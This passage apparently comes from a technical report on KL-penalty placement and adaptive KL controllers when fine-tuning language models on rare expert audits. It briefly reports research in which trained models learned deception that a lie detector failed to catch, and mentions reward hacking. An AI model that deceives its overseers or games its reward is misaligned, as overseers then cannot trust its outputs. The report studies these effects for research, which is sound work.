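Hu and colleagues defend normalizing over the whole batch by arguing that with 1,024 or more outputs, the mean and standard deviation are close to constant. Dividing by a constant would only change the learning rate. Their reasoning holds for audited rewards if the batch contains enough audits. At an audit rate of 1%, a batch of 1,024 has about ten audits, and its standard deviation is usually between 8 and 12. At 0.1%, more than a third of such batches have no audits, so the standard deviation again varies widely between batches.

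Normalizing within the group of outputs to one prompt, as GRPO does, is worse in this respect. With eight outputs per prompt and an audit rate of 1%, 92% of groups contain no audit. Hu and colleagues warn that when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, their standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages become very large. When the reward includes the KL penalty, the rewards in an unaudited group are ordinarily this close.

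### What normalization does when KL is in the loss

A separate KL loss is not divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *PowerAtlas* (2026), which applies GRPO to scheduling electricity and computing, notes that this loss may still contribute a gradient when all rewards in a group are equal. An unaudited group therefore contributes only the KL penalty, at its intended strength.

The audited reward is still divided by the batch's standard deviation. In the batch of 64 with one audit, the audited output's advantage is 98.4/12.4 ≈ 7.9 instead of 98.4. It is also 7.9 if the expert's score was 0.5, because the standard deviation halves along with the reward. When a batch has only one nonzero score, the normalized advantage therefore depends on that score's sign but not its size.

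Shrinking the reward but not the penalty raises the effective coefficient, as clipping does. The next table gives rough values of this coefficient, relative to β, for both placements. Each value is the average factor that normalization applies to the penalty, divided by the average factor it applies to the reward. The values are based on an assumed audit rate of 1%, true scores of 1 and the same KL part as before.

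| Outputs normalized together | Share without an audit | Effective coefficient, KL in the reward | Effective coefficient, KL in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 120 × β | 34 × β |
| 64 | 53% | 31 × β | 15 × β |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | about β | 10 × β |

Larger batches nearly restore the balance when KL is in the reward, because the divisor becomes steady and applies to both terms. They cannot restore it when KL is in the loss, because only the reward is divided by its standard deviation, which stays near 10 at this audit rate. Rarer audits worsen the imbalance. Lowering the audit rate from 4% to 1% roughly doubles the standard deviation, and therefore the effective KL coefficient.

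### Choosing a placement

KL works better in the loss than in the reward when batches are small or groups contain few audits. The effective coefficient is too high in both cases, but with KL in the loss a trainer can correct it by lowering β. At 64 outputs per batch, a β about 15 times smaller would restore the intended balance on average. Lowering β doesn't work with KL in the reward, because β cancels in the batches where the penalty is too strong. Even with KL in the loss, the trainer has to keep adjusting β as the scores change. If they rise from 0.5 to 1 during training, the standard deviation doubles and the old β is too high again.

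Including the KL penalty in the reward is the better choice when batches are large enough that every update contains several audits. Dividing the score and the penalty by the same number then preserves their ratio without any adjustment.

If the value model is the weak point, it helps to move the penalty out of the returns and into the loss. The value model then has to predict only the score, though it still needs many audits to learn to do that. The move also stops the penalty from favoring short outputs and early stopping, provided that the loss contains only each token's own divergence. Zhang and Ba prefer this token-level penalty for long reasoning tasks, but its optimum differs from the one that β defines for whole outputs.

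Noise alone is a weaker reason to choose a separate loss. *ARES* (2025) shows that merging the penalty into the reward increases the variance of the group's advantages, and recommends a separate loss partly for that reason. With audited rewards, the increase is tiny compared with the reward noise, whenever there is any. The KL part has a variance of 0.06, while one audit in a batch of 64 produces a variance of 154.

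Existing experiments give little direct guidance. Hu and colleagues tested one version of their algorithm with the KL penalty in the reward and another with it in the loss. The first scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, level with GRPO's 46.8, and drifted less from the reference. The second, which used a k2 loss, averaged 24.1% on mathematics problems that the model solved by writing code, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. But the two versions ran on different tasks, both also differed from GRPO in normalization, and neither was trained on rewards from rare audits.

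A trainer can also skip dividing by the standard deviation. Both placements then keep the intended ratio, apart from a small correction because each output counts toward its own group average. Audited rewards stay at full size, giving advantages near 100, so the learning rate has to be low enough to handle them.

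## Rules that adjust the KL coefficient during training

With a fixed β, the trainer decides how much reward must offset each nat of KL divergence and learns afterwards how far the policy moved. Some trainers instead set a target for the divergence and use a controller that raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers β when it is below.

### Why trainers adjust β

Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare. A policy that drifts further from the reference model usually earns more reward and writes less natural text, so one run may beat another only because it drifted further. In theory, each combination of β and reward has one optimum and therefore one KL value, but real runs can stop before they reach it.

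Setting a target KL divergence lets researchers compare runs at the same distance from the reference model. In one experiment, a small GPT-2 model was trained with five random seeds toward a target of 8 nats. Each output had 24 tokens, so the target allowed about a third of a nat per token on average.

Model size causes a similar problem, because a fixed β gives different KL values at different sizes, and the KL value affects how often the trained model deceives. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied how deception changes with scale in models with 600 million to 405 billion parameters, so they held the KL divergence near 0.15 for every model.

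### Ziegler's rule

After each batch, the rule computes the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction:

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

The gain, 0.1, sets how strongly β responds. If the KL divergence is 10% above the target, β rises by 1%. A divergence 20% above the target has the same effect as one ten times the target, because β can change by at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% per update. At that rate, β takes about 35 updates to double and about 34 to halve.

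These small steps add up over a long run. Two million outputs in batches of 1,024 make about 1,950 updates, enough to double β more than 50 times. Errors are common at the start of training because the policy equals the reference and the KL divergence is zero. The rule then lowers β by 2% per update until the divergence reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β falls to 13% of its initial value. The policy may then overshoot the target, and β needs about another 100 updates to recover.

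Training libraries usually write the rule in a slightly different form. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* computes

new β = β × (1 + e × n/horizon)

where n is a step count that the training code supplies and the horizon is a setting. The ratio n/horizon replaces the gain. If n counts outputs, a horizon of about 10,000 reproduces Ziegler's gain of 0.1 at a batch size of 1,024. The same horizon makes β change more slowly when batches are smaller:

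| Outputs per update | Gain | Largest change in β per update | Updates needed to double β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0064 | 0.13% | 542 |
| 256 | 0.026 | 0.51% | 136 |
| 512 | 0.051 | 1.0% | 68 |
| 1,024 | 0.102 | 2.0% | 34 |

In every row, β takes about 35,000 outputs to double. The code's comments describe n as the number of training steps, which a user could take to mean policy updates. If the user counted one step per update with a horizon of 10,000, β would take about 35,000 *updates* to double, so it would hardly change during a normal run.

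### PPO's earlier rule

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had proposed an adaptive penalty two years earlier, as one version of PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. After each policy update, their rule halves β if the KL divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target. Otherwise β stays the same. Ten consecutive doublings multiply β by 1,024, whereas ten updates at the maximum rate Ziegler's rule allows raise it by only 22%.

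The two rules also control different distances. PPO's rule uses KL(π_old ‖ π), the divergence between the policy before and after an update, so it limits the size of each step but not the total drift from the reference. For example, suppose the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, and each update moves it 0.01 nats in the same direction. After 100 updates it is 100 nats from where it started, because the divergence grows with the square of the shift in its mean.

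Schulman and colleagues compared their rule with fixed penalties and with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update. They scaled the scores on seven simulated robotics tasks so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged them. The adaptive penalty scored 0.68 to 0.74, depending on the target, and fixed penalties scored 0.62 to 0.72. Clipping reached 0.82 at its best setting. Adjusting β therefore gained little over a well-chosen fixed value, although it made the initial value unimportant.

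### Ten updates by hand

The next table applies both rules to the same invented KL measurements, with a target of 8 nats and an initial β of 0.1. The PPO column only illustrates how β would double or halve with these numbers, because PPO's actual rule uses a different divergence.

| Update | Measured KL | Relative error | Clipped error | New β, Ziegler's rule | New β, PPO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
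| 1 | 5.0 | −37.5% | −20% | 0.0980 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6.0 | −25% | −20% | 0.0960 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 7.2 | −10% | −10% | 0.0951 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0% | 0% | 0.0951 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 8.8 | +10% | +10% | 0.0960 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 10.0 | +25% | +20% | 0.0980 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 16.0 | +100% | +20% | 0.0999 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 10.0 | +25% | +20% | 0.1019 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 8.4 | +5% | +5% | 0.1024 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 7.6 | −5% | −5% | 0.1019 | 0.10 |

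Under Ziegler's rule, β stays between 0.095 and 0.102 even though the KL divergence more than triples. β also lags behind the divergence, which peaks at update 7 while β peaks at update 9. At update 4 the divergence is exactly on target and rising, but β is at its lowest.

The KL measurements are also noisy. In the earlier example of 1,000-token outputs that drift by 10 nats, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats per output. The average over a batch of 64 has a standard error of 0.56 nats, or about 6% of a 10-nat target. With Ziegler's gain, an error of that size changes β by about 0.6%, and over many updates such errors mostly cancel.

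A biased KL estimate is more serious, because the controller brings the *measured* value to the target. In the yes-or-no example, the true divergence is 0.368 nats but k2 averages 0.285, so a controller that uses k2 with a target of 0.285 would leave the true divergence at 0.368.

### Why the target determines the optimum

A controller changes the problem that training solves. With a target δ, training looks for the highest reward among policies whose divergence is at most δ. The standard way to solve such a constrained problem is to maximize

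expected reward − β × (KL − δ)

and to treat β as a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty coefficient that the algorithm adjusts until the constraint holds. For any given β, this differs from the ordinary objective only by the constant βδ, which the policy cannot affect. At the solution, β equals the extra reward that one more nat of drift would bring, at least for small changes.

In the two-action example with a reward of 1 and β = 0.5, the optimum has a KL divergence of 0.328 nats. Setting that value as the target gives the same policy. The two methods give different results once the size of the reward changes:

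| Reward of the better action | Probability with β fixed at 0.5 | β needed to reach 0.328 nats | Probability with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.05 | 88% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.5 | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5 | 88% |

With a fixed coefficient, the policy drifts only a little when the reward for drifting is small, but with a KL target it uses the full KL allowance even if it gains little from doing so. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) makes the same point about constraints in general. Multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best constrained policy unchanged and multiplies the required coefficient by that constant.

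The KL target can therefore correct some of the errors that raise the effective coefficient. If clipping shrinks the average audited reward to a tenth of its true size, a controller can lower β to a tenth and restore the intended amount of drift, but not its direction. If clipping gives scores of 0.5 and 1 the same reward, the policy still favors the two kinds of output equally. A penalty with the gradient of the reversed divergence also keeps the wrong balance between rare and common outputs, whatever its coefficient.

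A controller cannot push the policy away from the reference model either. If the reward does not move the policy as far as the target KL, β keeps falling. Under Ziegler's rule, 350 updates with the clipped error at its lower limit reduce β to less than a thousandth of its starting value. The penalty then provides almost no resistance to later changes in the policy, including those caused by a noisy reward.

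### Integral, proportional and derivative control

The usual update for a Lagrange multiplier is

new β = β + K × (KL − δ), or zero if the result is negative

Each update adds the latest error to β, so β depends on the sum of all past errors. Engineers call this integral control. Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller", but it multiplies β by a factor at each update, so the logarithm of β is roughly a running sum of errors. In the terms used by Stooke and colleagues, this is also integral control.

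Integral control removes lasting errors because β keeps changing until the divergence reaches the target. It also tends to oscillate, because when an excessive divergence returns to the target, β is still high from the earlier errors and pushes the divergence below the target.

The linear model shows the size of this effect for a learning rate of 0.04, exact rewards of 1 and a target of 0.328 nats. With β fixed at 0.5, a small deviation from the balance shrinks steadily, halving in about 35 updates. With Ziegler's rule, the deviation oscillates with a period of about 125 updates, and each swing is a little over half as large as the previous one. The calculation assumes that the relative error stays below 20%.

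A PID controller adds two terms. Applied to the KL divergence, the version by Stooke and colleagues sets

β = K_P × (KL − δ) + K_I × (sum of past errors) + K_D × (latest increase in KL)

with a minimum of zero for β and for the running sum. The three terms do different jobs:

- The proportional term, K_P, responds to the current error. It disappears as soon as the divergence returns to the target, so it damps oscillations.
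- The integral term, K_I, builds up while an error lasts. It supplies the nonzero β that the policy needs even when the divergence is exactly on target.
- The derivative term, K_D, responds to a rising divergence before it reaches the target. In this version it ignores decreases, so it slows movement away from the reference but not movement back.

In the linear model, if a proportional term raises β by a further 1% for each 1% by which the divergence exceeds the target, each swing is about a fifth as large as the one before it.

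Stooke and colleagues tested PID control on simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. With integral control alone, the number of hazard contacts often overshot its limit or oscillated. A higher integral gain stopped the oscillations but reduced the reward, because the penalty coefficient swung between extremes. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of settings. In a further test, a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

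*Saute RL* (2022), from another group, found less benefit, with no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its own set of tasks after extensive tuning. On one driving task, PID control had a lower average safety cost (13.7 versus 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 versus 64). Neither study controlled the KL divergence of a language model, so their results show how PID control behaves on noisy constraints but not which gains would work for KL control.

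Stooke and colleagues made two other changes that matter when β can become large. They divide the whole objective by 1 plus the coefficient to limit the size of each update. In the linear model, an update without this division multiplies the displacement by 1 − 0.04β, so any β above 50 makes the policy overshoot the reference by more each time. They also train separate value models for the reward and the cost, because a single model that predicts the reward minus the penalty becomes outdated whenever β changes.

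### Current controllers and their safeguards

Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, uses a PID-style controller to train an 8-billion-parameter model that works with images and videos. The model calls tools such as zooming and object tracking. Zhou's rule multiplies β by

1 + 0.30 × e + 0.05 × I + 0.10 × Δe

where e is the measured KL divergence minus a target of 0.15 nats per token, I is the sum of these errors, and Δe is the latest change in the error. After ten updates at a steady 0.20 nats, e is 0.05 and I is 0.5, so β rises by 1.5% + 2.5% = 4%.

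Zhou's formula has the same three terms as Stooke's, but they act differently because they set the *change* in β. The proportional term accumulates in the logarithm of β, as an integral term would, and the derivative term provides the damping. The integral term accumulates twice, so if the divergence has been too high for a long time, β can keep rising after the divergence returns to the target, until a period below the target reduces the accumulated error.

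Several safeguards limit this risk. Zhou caps the sum at 5 in either direction, so the integral term can change β by at most 25% per update, and keeps β between 0.001 and 100. The controller uses a running average of the KL divergence in which each new measurement has a weight of 10%, so a single spike has little immediate effect. The derivative term stays off for the first 100 steps. Zhou reports that the divergence was below 0.2 nats per token with these settings, while without the safeguards it was over 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This is evidence that limiting drift helped, but it does not show whether the controller works better than a well-chosen fixed β.

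Zhou's target of 0.15 nats per token also differs greatly from Ziegler's target of 8 nats per output. At Zhou's target, a 1,000-token output would have a total divergence of 150 nats. With scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty on whole outputs, the optimal policy can reach that divergence only if β is below 0.007.

*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by exp(α × (KL − target)), where α sets how fast β changes. Equal errors above and below the target cancel exactly, whereas under Ziegler's rule a 2% rise followed by a 2% fall lowers β by 0.04%. PowerGenie's rule keeps β within fixed limits but doesn't clip the error.

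*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the KL coefficient according to whether the average reward in a batch is positive or negative, without using a target KL. It trains a student model on a reward derived from the change that reinforcement learning made to a teacher model. The scale of this reward depends on the teacher's training and is unknown, so the trainer cannot choose a coefficient in advance. The controller requires a reward in every batch, which rare audits alone do not provide.

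### Where controllers remain in use

Early open-source libraries adopted Ziegler's rule. Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, included it in their RL4LMs library and generally set the gain to 0.2. With Ziegler's clipping limits, β could then double in 18 updates.

Some of the main tools later dropped the rule. Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used library for training language models, still had an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4 but a later rewrite deleted it. Open-instruct, another training library, now uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. Recipes without a KL penalty have no coefficient to adjust. According to Lambert, work on regularization now focuses on the difference between the policy being trained and the version that generated its outputs. This difference is closer to the one used in PPO's 2017 rule than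 to Ziegler's distance from the reference, but current methods exclude the affected tokens from the gradient instead of adjusting a coefficient.

OpenDILab still provides both adaptive and fixed KL controllers, and PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documents Ziegler's rule for the TorchRL library. Recent work by Hollinsworth and colleagues and by Zhou uses controllers to compare models at equal drift and to limit drift while a model keeps learning after deployment. In both cases, rewards are available throughout training. When rewards come from rare audits, the KL divergence that the controller measures depends partly on how recently an audit last changed the policy.

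## How an adaptive coefficient responds to a rare large reward

An adaptive KL controller adjusts the penalty coefficient β using only the measured KL divergence, so it raises β by the same amount whether the policy moved because of an expert's correction, audit noise or a reward hack.

In the linear model, the pull toward the reference is β times the displacement. The calculations below extend that model by letting β change during training. They are not results from training runs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies training on noisy rewards, derives a similar pull for a fixed β. That pull is proportional to the difference between the policy's and the reference's log-odds of a bad output.

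### From one audit to the next

In the earlier example with one output per update, an audit every 100 updates moved the log-odds by 4, with a learning rate of 0.04. Suppose Ziegler's rule now replaces the fixed β of 0.5. The target is 0.328 nats, the KL divergence at the intended displacement of 2, and the controller measures the divergence exactly. After several audits, the run settles into a repeating cycle:

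| Updates since the audit | Displacement x | Probability of the better action | KL in nats | β | Pull βx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 99% | 0.65 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 3.5 | 97% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 75 | 1.2 | 76% | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 100, just before the next audit | 0.8 | 70% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.2 |

The audit raises the KL divergence to twice its target, but the rule can raise β by only 2% per update. So β is lowest right after the audit and peaks about 50 updates later, when the divergence is already back on target. β then stays above its average for another 20 updates or so, while the policy is closer to the reference than intended. β is nearly the same 25 and 75 updates after the audit, although the divergence differs by a factor of almost four.

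In this settled cycle, the controller erodes the correction slightly less than a fixed β of 0.5, which left a displacement of 0.62 before each audit, because the average β has dropped to 0.44. The controller erodes more of the correction in the first cycle. If β is still 0.5 when an audit arrives, it climbs to about 0.87 within 30 updates, and the displacement falls to 0.5 by the next audit.

Gaps between real audits vary, and in this example about one in twenty lasts more than 300 updates. By the end of such a gap, the controller has reduced β to about 0.0045. The KL penalty therefore weakens before it can remove the whole correction, and the displacement is still about 0.5. A fixed β of 0.5 would have reduced it to 0.01.

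The KL penalty then barely opposes the next audit's update. The displacement jumps to 4.5 and takes about 230 updates to return to 2, compared with 50 in the settled cycle. If two more audits arrive 100 and 200 updates later, they push the displacement to about 9.5. An expert's mistake, or an accidental wording change in the audited output, would last just as long as a valid correction.

### When β and the displacement rise together

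Once a run has settled, the average update is zero, so the average pull must equal the average reward: E[βx] = r. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives

average displacement = (r − Cov(β, x)) / E[β]

With a fixed β, the covariance between β and the displacement is zero, and the average displacement is r/β. If β tends to be high when the displacement is high, the covariance is positive, and the policy stays closer to the reference than it would under a fixed β with the same average. For example, if β averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the displacement has a standard deviation of 2, a correlation of 0.5 between them lowers the average displacement from 2 to 1.8, while a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 2.2.

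The sign depends on how quickly β responds. Ziegler's rule responds slowly, because each update only adds a small amount to log β. Let ℓ be log β before an update and a the change the update makes to it. In a settled run, a averages zero and ℓ² has the same average before and after the update, which requires

Cov(ℓ, a) = −½ × average of a²

The rule limits a to about 0.02 in either direction, so this covariance lies between −0.0002 and 0. A batch's β is therefore almost unrelated to the clipped error that batch produces. The covariance between β and the displacement itself is slightly negative in the 100-update cycle, at about −0.04, because β is near its minimum when the displacement is largest. The average displacement is 2.35, compared with 2.27 for a fixed β of 0.44.

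The result is similar with larger batches. With 64 outputs per update and an audit rate of 1%, small deviations from the balance follow nearly linear equations. Ziegler's rule then leaves both the average displacement and its standard deviation of 0.25 unchanged, so the policy is no steadier, but β varies by about 30% around its average.

The earlier proportional term raises β by a further 1% for each 1% by which the divergence exceeds the target. Adding it steadies the policy, partly by weakening the corrections that moved the policy furthest. At a 1% audit rate, the standard deviation of the displacement falls from 0.25 to 0.17, and the average displacement is only about 1% lower than under a fixed β with the same average. At a 0.1% audit rate, the standard deviation falls from 0.79 to about 0.52, but the average displacement is about 9% lower than under the fixed β.

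Some methods link the penalty to the reward on purpose. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) scales each sample's KL penalty by its reward, so low-reward samples can change more freely and high-reward samples stay closer to the initial model. This is meant to allow large corrections early and prevent reward hacking late in training. The rule works when every sample has a reward, but with audited rewards it would remove most of the penalty from unaudited outputs, as if they were bad, and apply the strongest penalty to the outputs that the expert approved.

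### How noise uses up the KL target

The noise itself has a larger effect. An audited reward multiplies the gradient of the whole output's log-probability. If the expert approves a medical summary because its dosages are right, the update also makes the summary's opening phrase and sentence lengths more probable. These accidental changes average to zero over many audits, but at any moment the policy has drifted in many directions unrelated to the expert's score. The KL divergence includes that drift, and the controller raises β to limit it.

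Shifting the log-odds between two equally likely options by a small amount x adds about x²/8 nats of KL divergence. A single choice can add at most 0.69 nats, so a divergence of 8 nats must be spread over many choices. If a correction shifts 256 independent choices by 0.5 each, their combined displacement is √(256 × 0.5²) = 8, and the divergence is about 8²/8 = 8 nats.

Suppose the expert's scores move the policy in one such combined direction, and audit noise moves it in d directions. With V as the variance of the average reward in a batch, the linear model gives each noisy direction a variance of about cV/(2β). The expected divergence is then

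KL ≈ (1/8) × [r²/β² + d × cV/(2β)]

The term r²/β² comes from the useful displacement and the rest from noise. A controller adjusts β until the total equals the target. The table uses r = 1, a target of 8 nats, 100 noisy directions and a learning rate of 0.01:

| Audit rate | Outputs per update | β at the target | Useful displacement | KL from noise, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | any | 0.125 | 8.0 | 0 |
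| 1% | 64 | 0.131 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 256 | 0.141 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 64 | 0.200 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

In the last row, noise accounts for more than half of the divergence. The logged KL would look on target at 8 nats, even though the useful displacement was 37% smaller than intended. A fixed β of 0.125 would keep the useful displacement at 8 and let the total divergence rise to 15.8 nats. A trainer who cares about total drift might still prefer the controller, but the controller does not preserve the balance between the expert's scores and the penalty.

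The results depend heavily on the assumed number of noisy directions. With 1,000 directions instead of 100, an audit rate of 1% would already reduce the useful displacement to about 5. A language model has far more than 1,000 parameters, but many of them affect the same choices, and nobody has measured how many noisy directions there are in audited training. Halving the learning rate would raise the useful displacement in the last row from 5.0 to 6.3.

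*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that limiting how far a model's language drifts also limits the expected reward it can reach, even without noise from rare rewards. The theorem concerns the best policy within the limit. A noisy policy uses some of its allowed drift on changes that earn no reward.

The controller still has an advantage over a fixed β when all rewards shrink by the same factor. If rewards in the 0.1% case with 64 outputs shrank to a tenth of their size, the useful displacement with β fixed at 0.125 would fall from 8 to 0.8. A controller would lower β to about 0.013 and reach 7.6, more than the 5.0 it reached with full-size rewards.

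The improvement over 5.0 comes from slower learning, which reduces noise. Shrinking the reward and β together has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. But the policy needs roughly 1/(cβ) updates to approach its balance, which is 500 at β = 0.2 and about 7,600 at β = 0.013. Few runs that depend on expert audits would last that long.

### What random rewards do to a policy

If every output to a prompt deserves the same score, an audited reward carries no information about which output is better. Experiments that reward outputs at random therefore isolate the noise in an audited reward.

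In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on synthetic arithmetic problems. They drew each reward independently at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. The first version saved in mid-training, the stage that follows general pretraining and uses more carefully selected data, answered 13.5% of the test problems correctly. After 500 steps, eight runs starting from this version had gained 26.8 percentage points on average, mainly because four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

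These results support the idea that random rewards can move a policy a long way, and in directions that matter for its answers. They also show that a variance formula leaves out a lot. In the linear model, random rewards give an average displacement of zero, with runs scattered evenly around the reference. An average gain of 26.8 points suggests that some part of training turned the noise into a consistent change. (Accuracy is not KL divergence, and a small displacement in a sensitive direction could change accuracy a great deal.)

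The starting model is part of the explanation. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions on the same outputs with the same random rewards. The version from the end of pretraining gained 0.6 points on average, and the slightly later one gained 4.5.

The prompt also affected the results. With the questions replaced by random tokens but the instruction to solve a math problem kept, one version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. With random tokens alone, every test result stayed between 14.5% and 23%. In audited training, the same amount of noise could therefore be harmless with one model or set of prompts and have a large effect with another.

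Noise in the rewards can also push the policy in a consistent direction, because PPO and GRPO limit the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random rewards reduce the policy's entropy when the upper and lower clipping limits are equally far from 1. The effect appeared in three model families, and the experiments covered several kinds of random reward, including coin tosses and draws from a normal distribution.

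Lower entropy raises the KL divergence unless the policy's outputs also become more probable under the reference. A controller that responded to this rise would increase β, even though the expert's scores had not caused the rise. A larger β pulls the policy back from the expert's corrections as well as from the noise. The size of this effect at a 1% audit rate is unknown, since these experiments rewarded 30% or 70% of outputs by coin toss.

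### When the controller follows the median

If the measured divergence is usually much more than 20% away from the target, Ziegler's rule clips nearly every error, so each batch raises or lowers β by about 2% regardless of the error's size. β stops drifting only when the divergence is above the target about as often as below it. The target then sets the *median* of the measured divergence, while the average can be much higher.

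Rare audits make the divergence very high for a short time and low for a long time. Suppose an audit arrives every 100 updates, 13% of each correction remains when the next audit arrives, and the gain is small enough that β barely changes between audits. Suppose also that the divergence is proportional to the squared displacement, which is reasonable when many small choices contribute. The divergence is then within 20% of its median for only about ten of the 100 updates, and its average is 1.8 times the median. If the median is at a target of 8 nats, the average would be about 14.5 nats.

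If audits come at random times with the same average spacing, the average KL is about four times the median, so the same target would give an average of about 33 nats. The difference is small in the two-action example, where the average is 0.35 nats and the target is 0.33, because the KL of a single choice can't exceed 0.69 nats. Frequent audits also remove most of the difference. With 64 outputs per update and a 1% audit rate, the average exceeds the median by about 2%.

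Errors in the KL estimate can have the same effect. Near the reference, where an output's log-ratio has a variance of about twice the divergence K, the relative error of k1 in a batch of B independent outputs is about √(2/(KB)):

| Divergence per output | 64 outputs | 512 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 nats | 6% | 2% |
| 0.5 nats | 25% | 9% |
| 0.15 nats | 46% | 16% |

At 8 nats the estimate is accurate enough for the rule to respond in proportion to the error, but at 0.15 nats and 64 outputs, the error exceeds the clip in most batches. Clipping slows the controller but doesn't bias it much, because averages of k1 are distributed roughly symmetrically, with a median close to their mean.

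The rare spikes in k3 are more of a problem. A single token with a log-ratio of −10 adds about 340 nats to the average of a 64-output batch. The clip limits the resulting increase in β to 2%, which protects well against one bad measurement. But k3 is unbiased only if the rare spikes count in full. If they make up a large part of the true divergence, clipping away most of their effect will leave the true average above the target.

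A controller that sums the unclipped errors keeps the average divergence on target as long as β does not reach a lower limit, but one extreme measurement can change β a great deal.

### Evidence from training runs

None of the experiments below combines random audits with an adaptive KL controller, so each one tests only part of this account.

Hollinsworth and colleagues published the range of β in five runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used an unclipped PID controller with a KL target of 0.15. A lie detector decided which training examples a simulated expert would judge, so the reviews were not random. The judgments trained a reward model, which then scored every output during reinforcement learning. The policy therefore received frequent rewards, and the results show how much β can vary even without audit noise. The runs differed in the share of deceptive responses that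 the detector caught:

| Share of deceptive responses caught | Mean β | Median β | Lowest β | Highest β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 7.76 |
| 69.5% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 79.8% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 90.3% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 98.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

In four runs, the highest β was five to nine times the lowest. In the fifth, β reached 7.76, about 60 times that run's median. The data set and batch size imply about 430 updates per run, so a single update at 7.76 would raise the mean β by only 0.018. The mean was 0.10 above the median, so β was probably high for more than one update.

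These statistics do not show what caused the peak, but the controller's settings make such a peak possible after one unusual batch. Its proportional gain is 5, so each 0.01 above the target adds 0.05 to β. The derivative gain is 50, but smoothing reduces the immediate effect of a change to 1%. If the measured divergence jumped from 0.15 to 1.5 in one batch, the proportional term would add 6.75 and the derivative term about 0.7, bringing β to about 7.6. For the same jump, Ziegler's rule would have raised β by 2%.

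All five runs also reached the minimum β of 0.05. Hollinsworth and colleagues set this minimum to keep β from collapsing to zero when the divergence temporarily fell below the target, as it does during a long gap between audits. They report stable control without oscillation or overshoot, and average divergences close to the target, so the controller still worked over the whole run despite the peak of 7.76. The average divergence can be stable even when the penalty changes greatly from one update to the next.

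They then repeated the experiment on Llama models of several sizes with a fixed β. The KL divergence was higher when the detector caught fewer lies, because the policy could earn more reward for the same amount of drift. The rate of undetected deception was still very close to the rate in the PID runs, so using a fixed coefficient instead of a controller made little difference to that outcome. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with audited rewards, whose noise makes the two methods behave differently in the linear model.

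The final training phase of Zhou's image and video model more closely resembles the period between audits. The model keeps training without correct answers and earns reward for agreeing with a consensus of its own outputs. When the outputs disagree too much, the trainer drops the reward gradient and applies only the KL penalty, while adjusting β to keep the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token. But the penalty in this phase pulls the policy toward a slowly moving average of itself, so updates without a reward do not return it to the original model.

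*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compares PPO runs that trained a 125-million-parameter model to give helpful and harmless answers. One run used Ziegler's controller with an initial β of 0.05, and another had no KL control. With the controller, the reward began to drop in the middle of training, which is consistent with an overly strong penalty. Without it, the reward stayed higher, but the KL divergence was much larger.

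Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy's large deviation from the initial model, which made the KL term so large that it dominated the reward. This fits the delayed reaction in the 100-update cycle, where the pull stays strong after the divergence has started to fall. But the penalty is β times the divergence, so a large deviation would increase it even if β were fixed.

The evidence is also thin. The comparison shows a single random seed, and Zhu and colleagues observed instability in PPO even without the controller. Performance declined more in smaller models, so a 125-million-parameter model may exaggerate the problem. A reward model scored the outputs throughout, so rare rewards did not cause the deviation. Most importantly, the experiment compared the adaptive penalty only with no penalty, so it can't show whether a fixed β would have prevented the drop.

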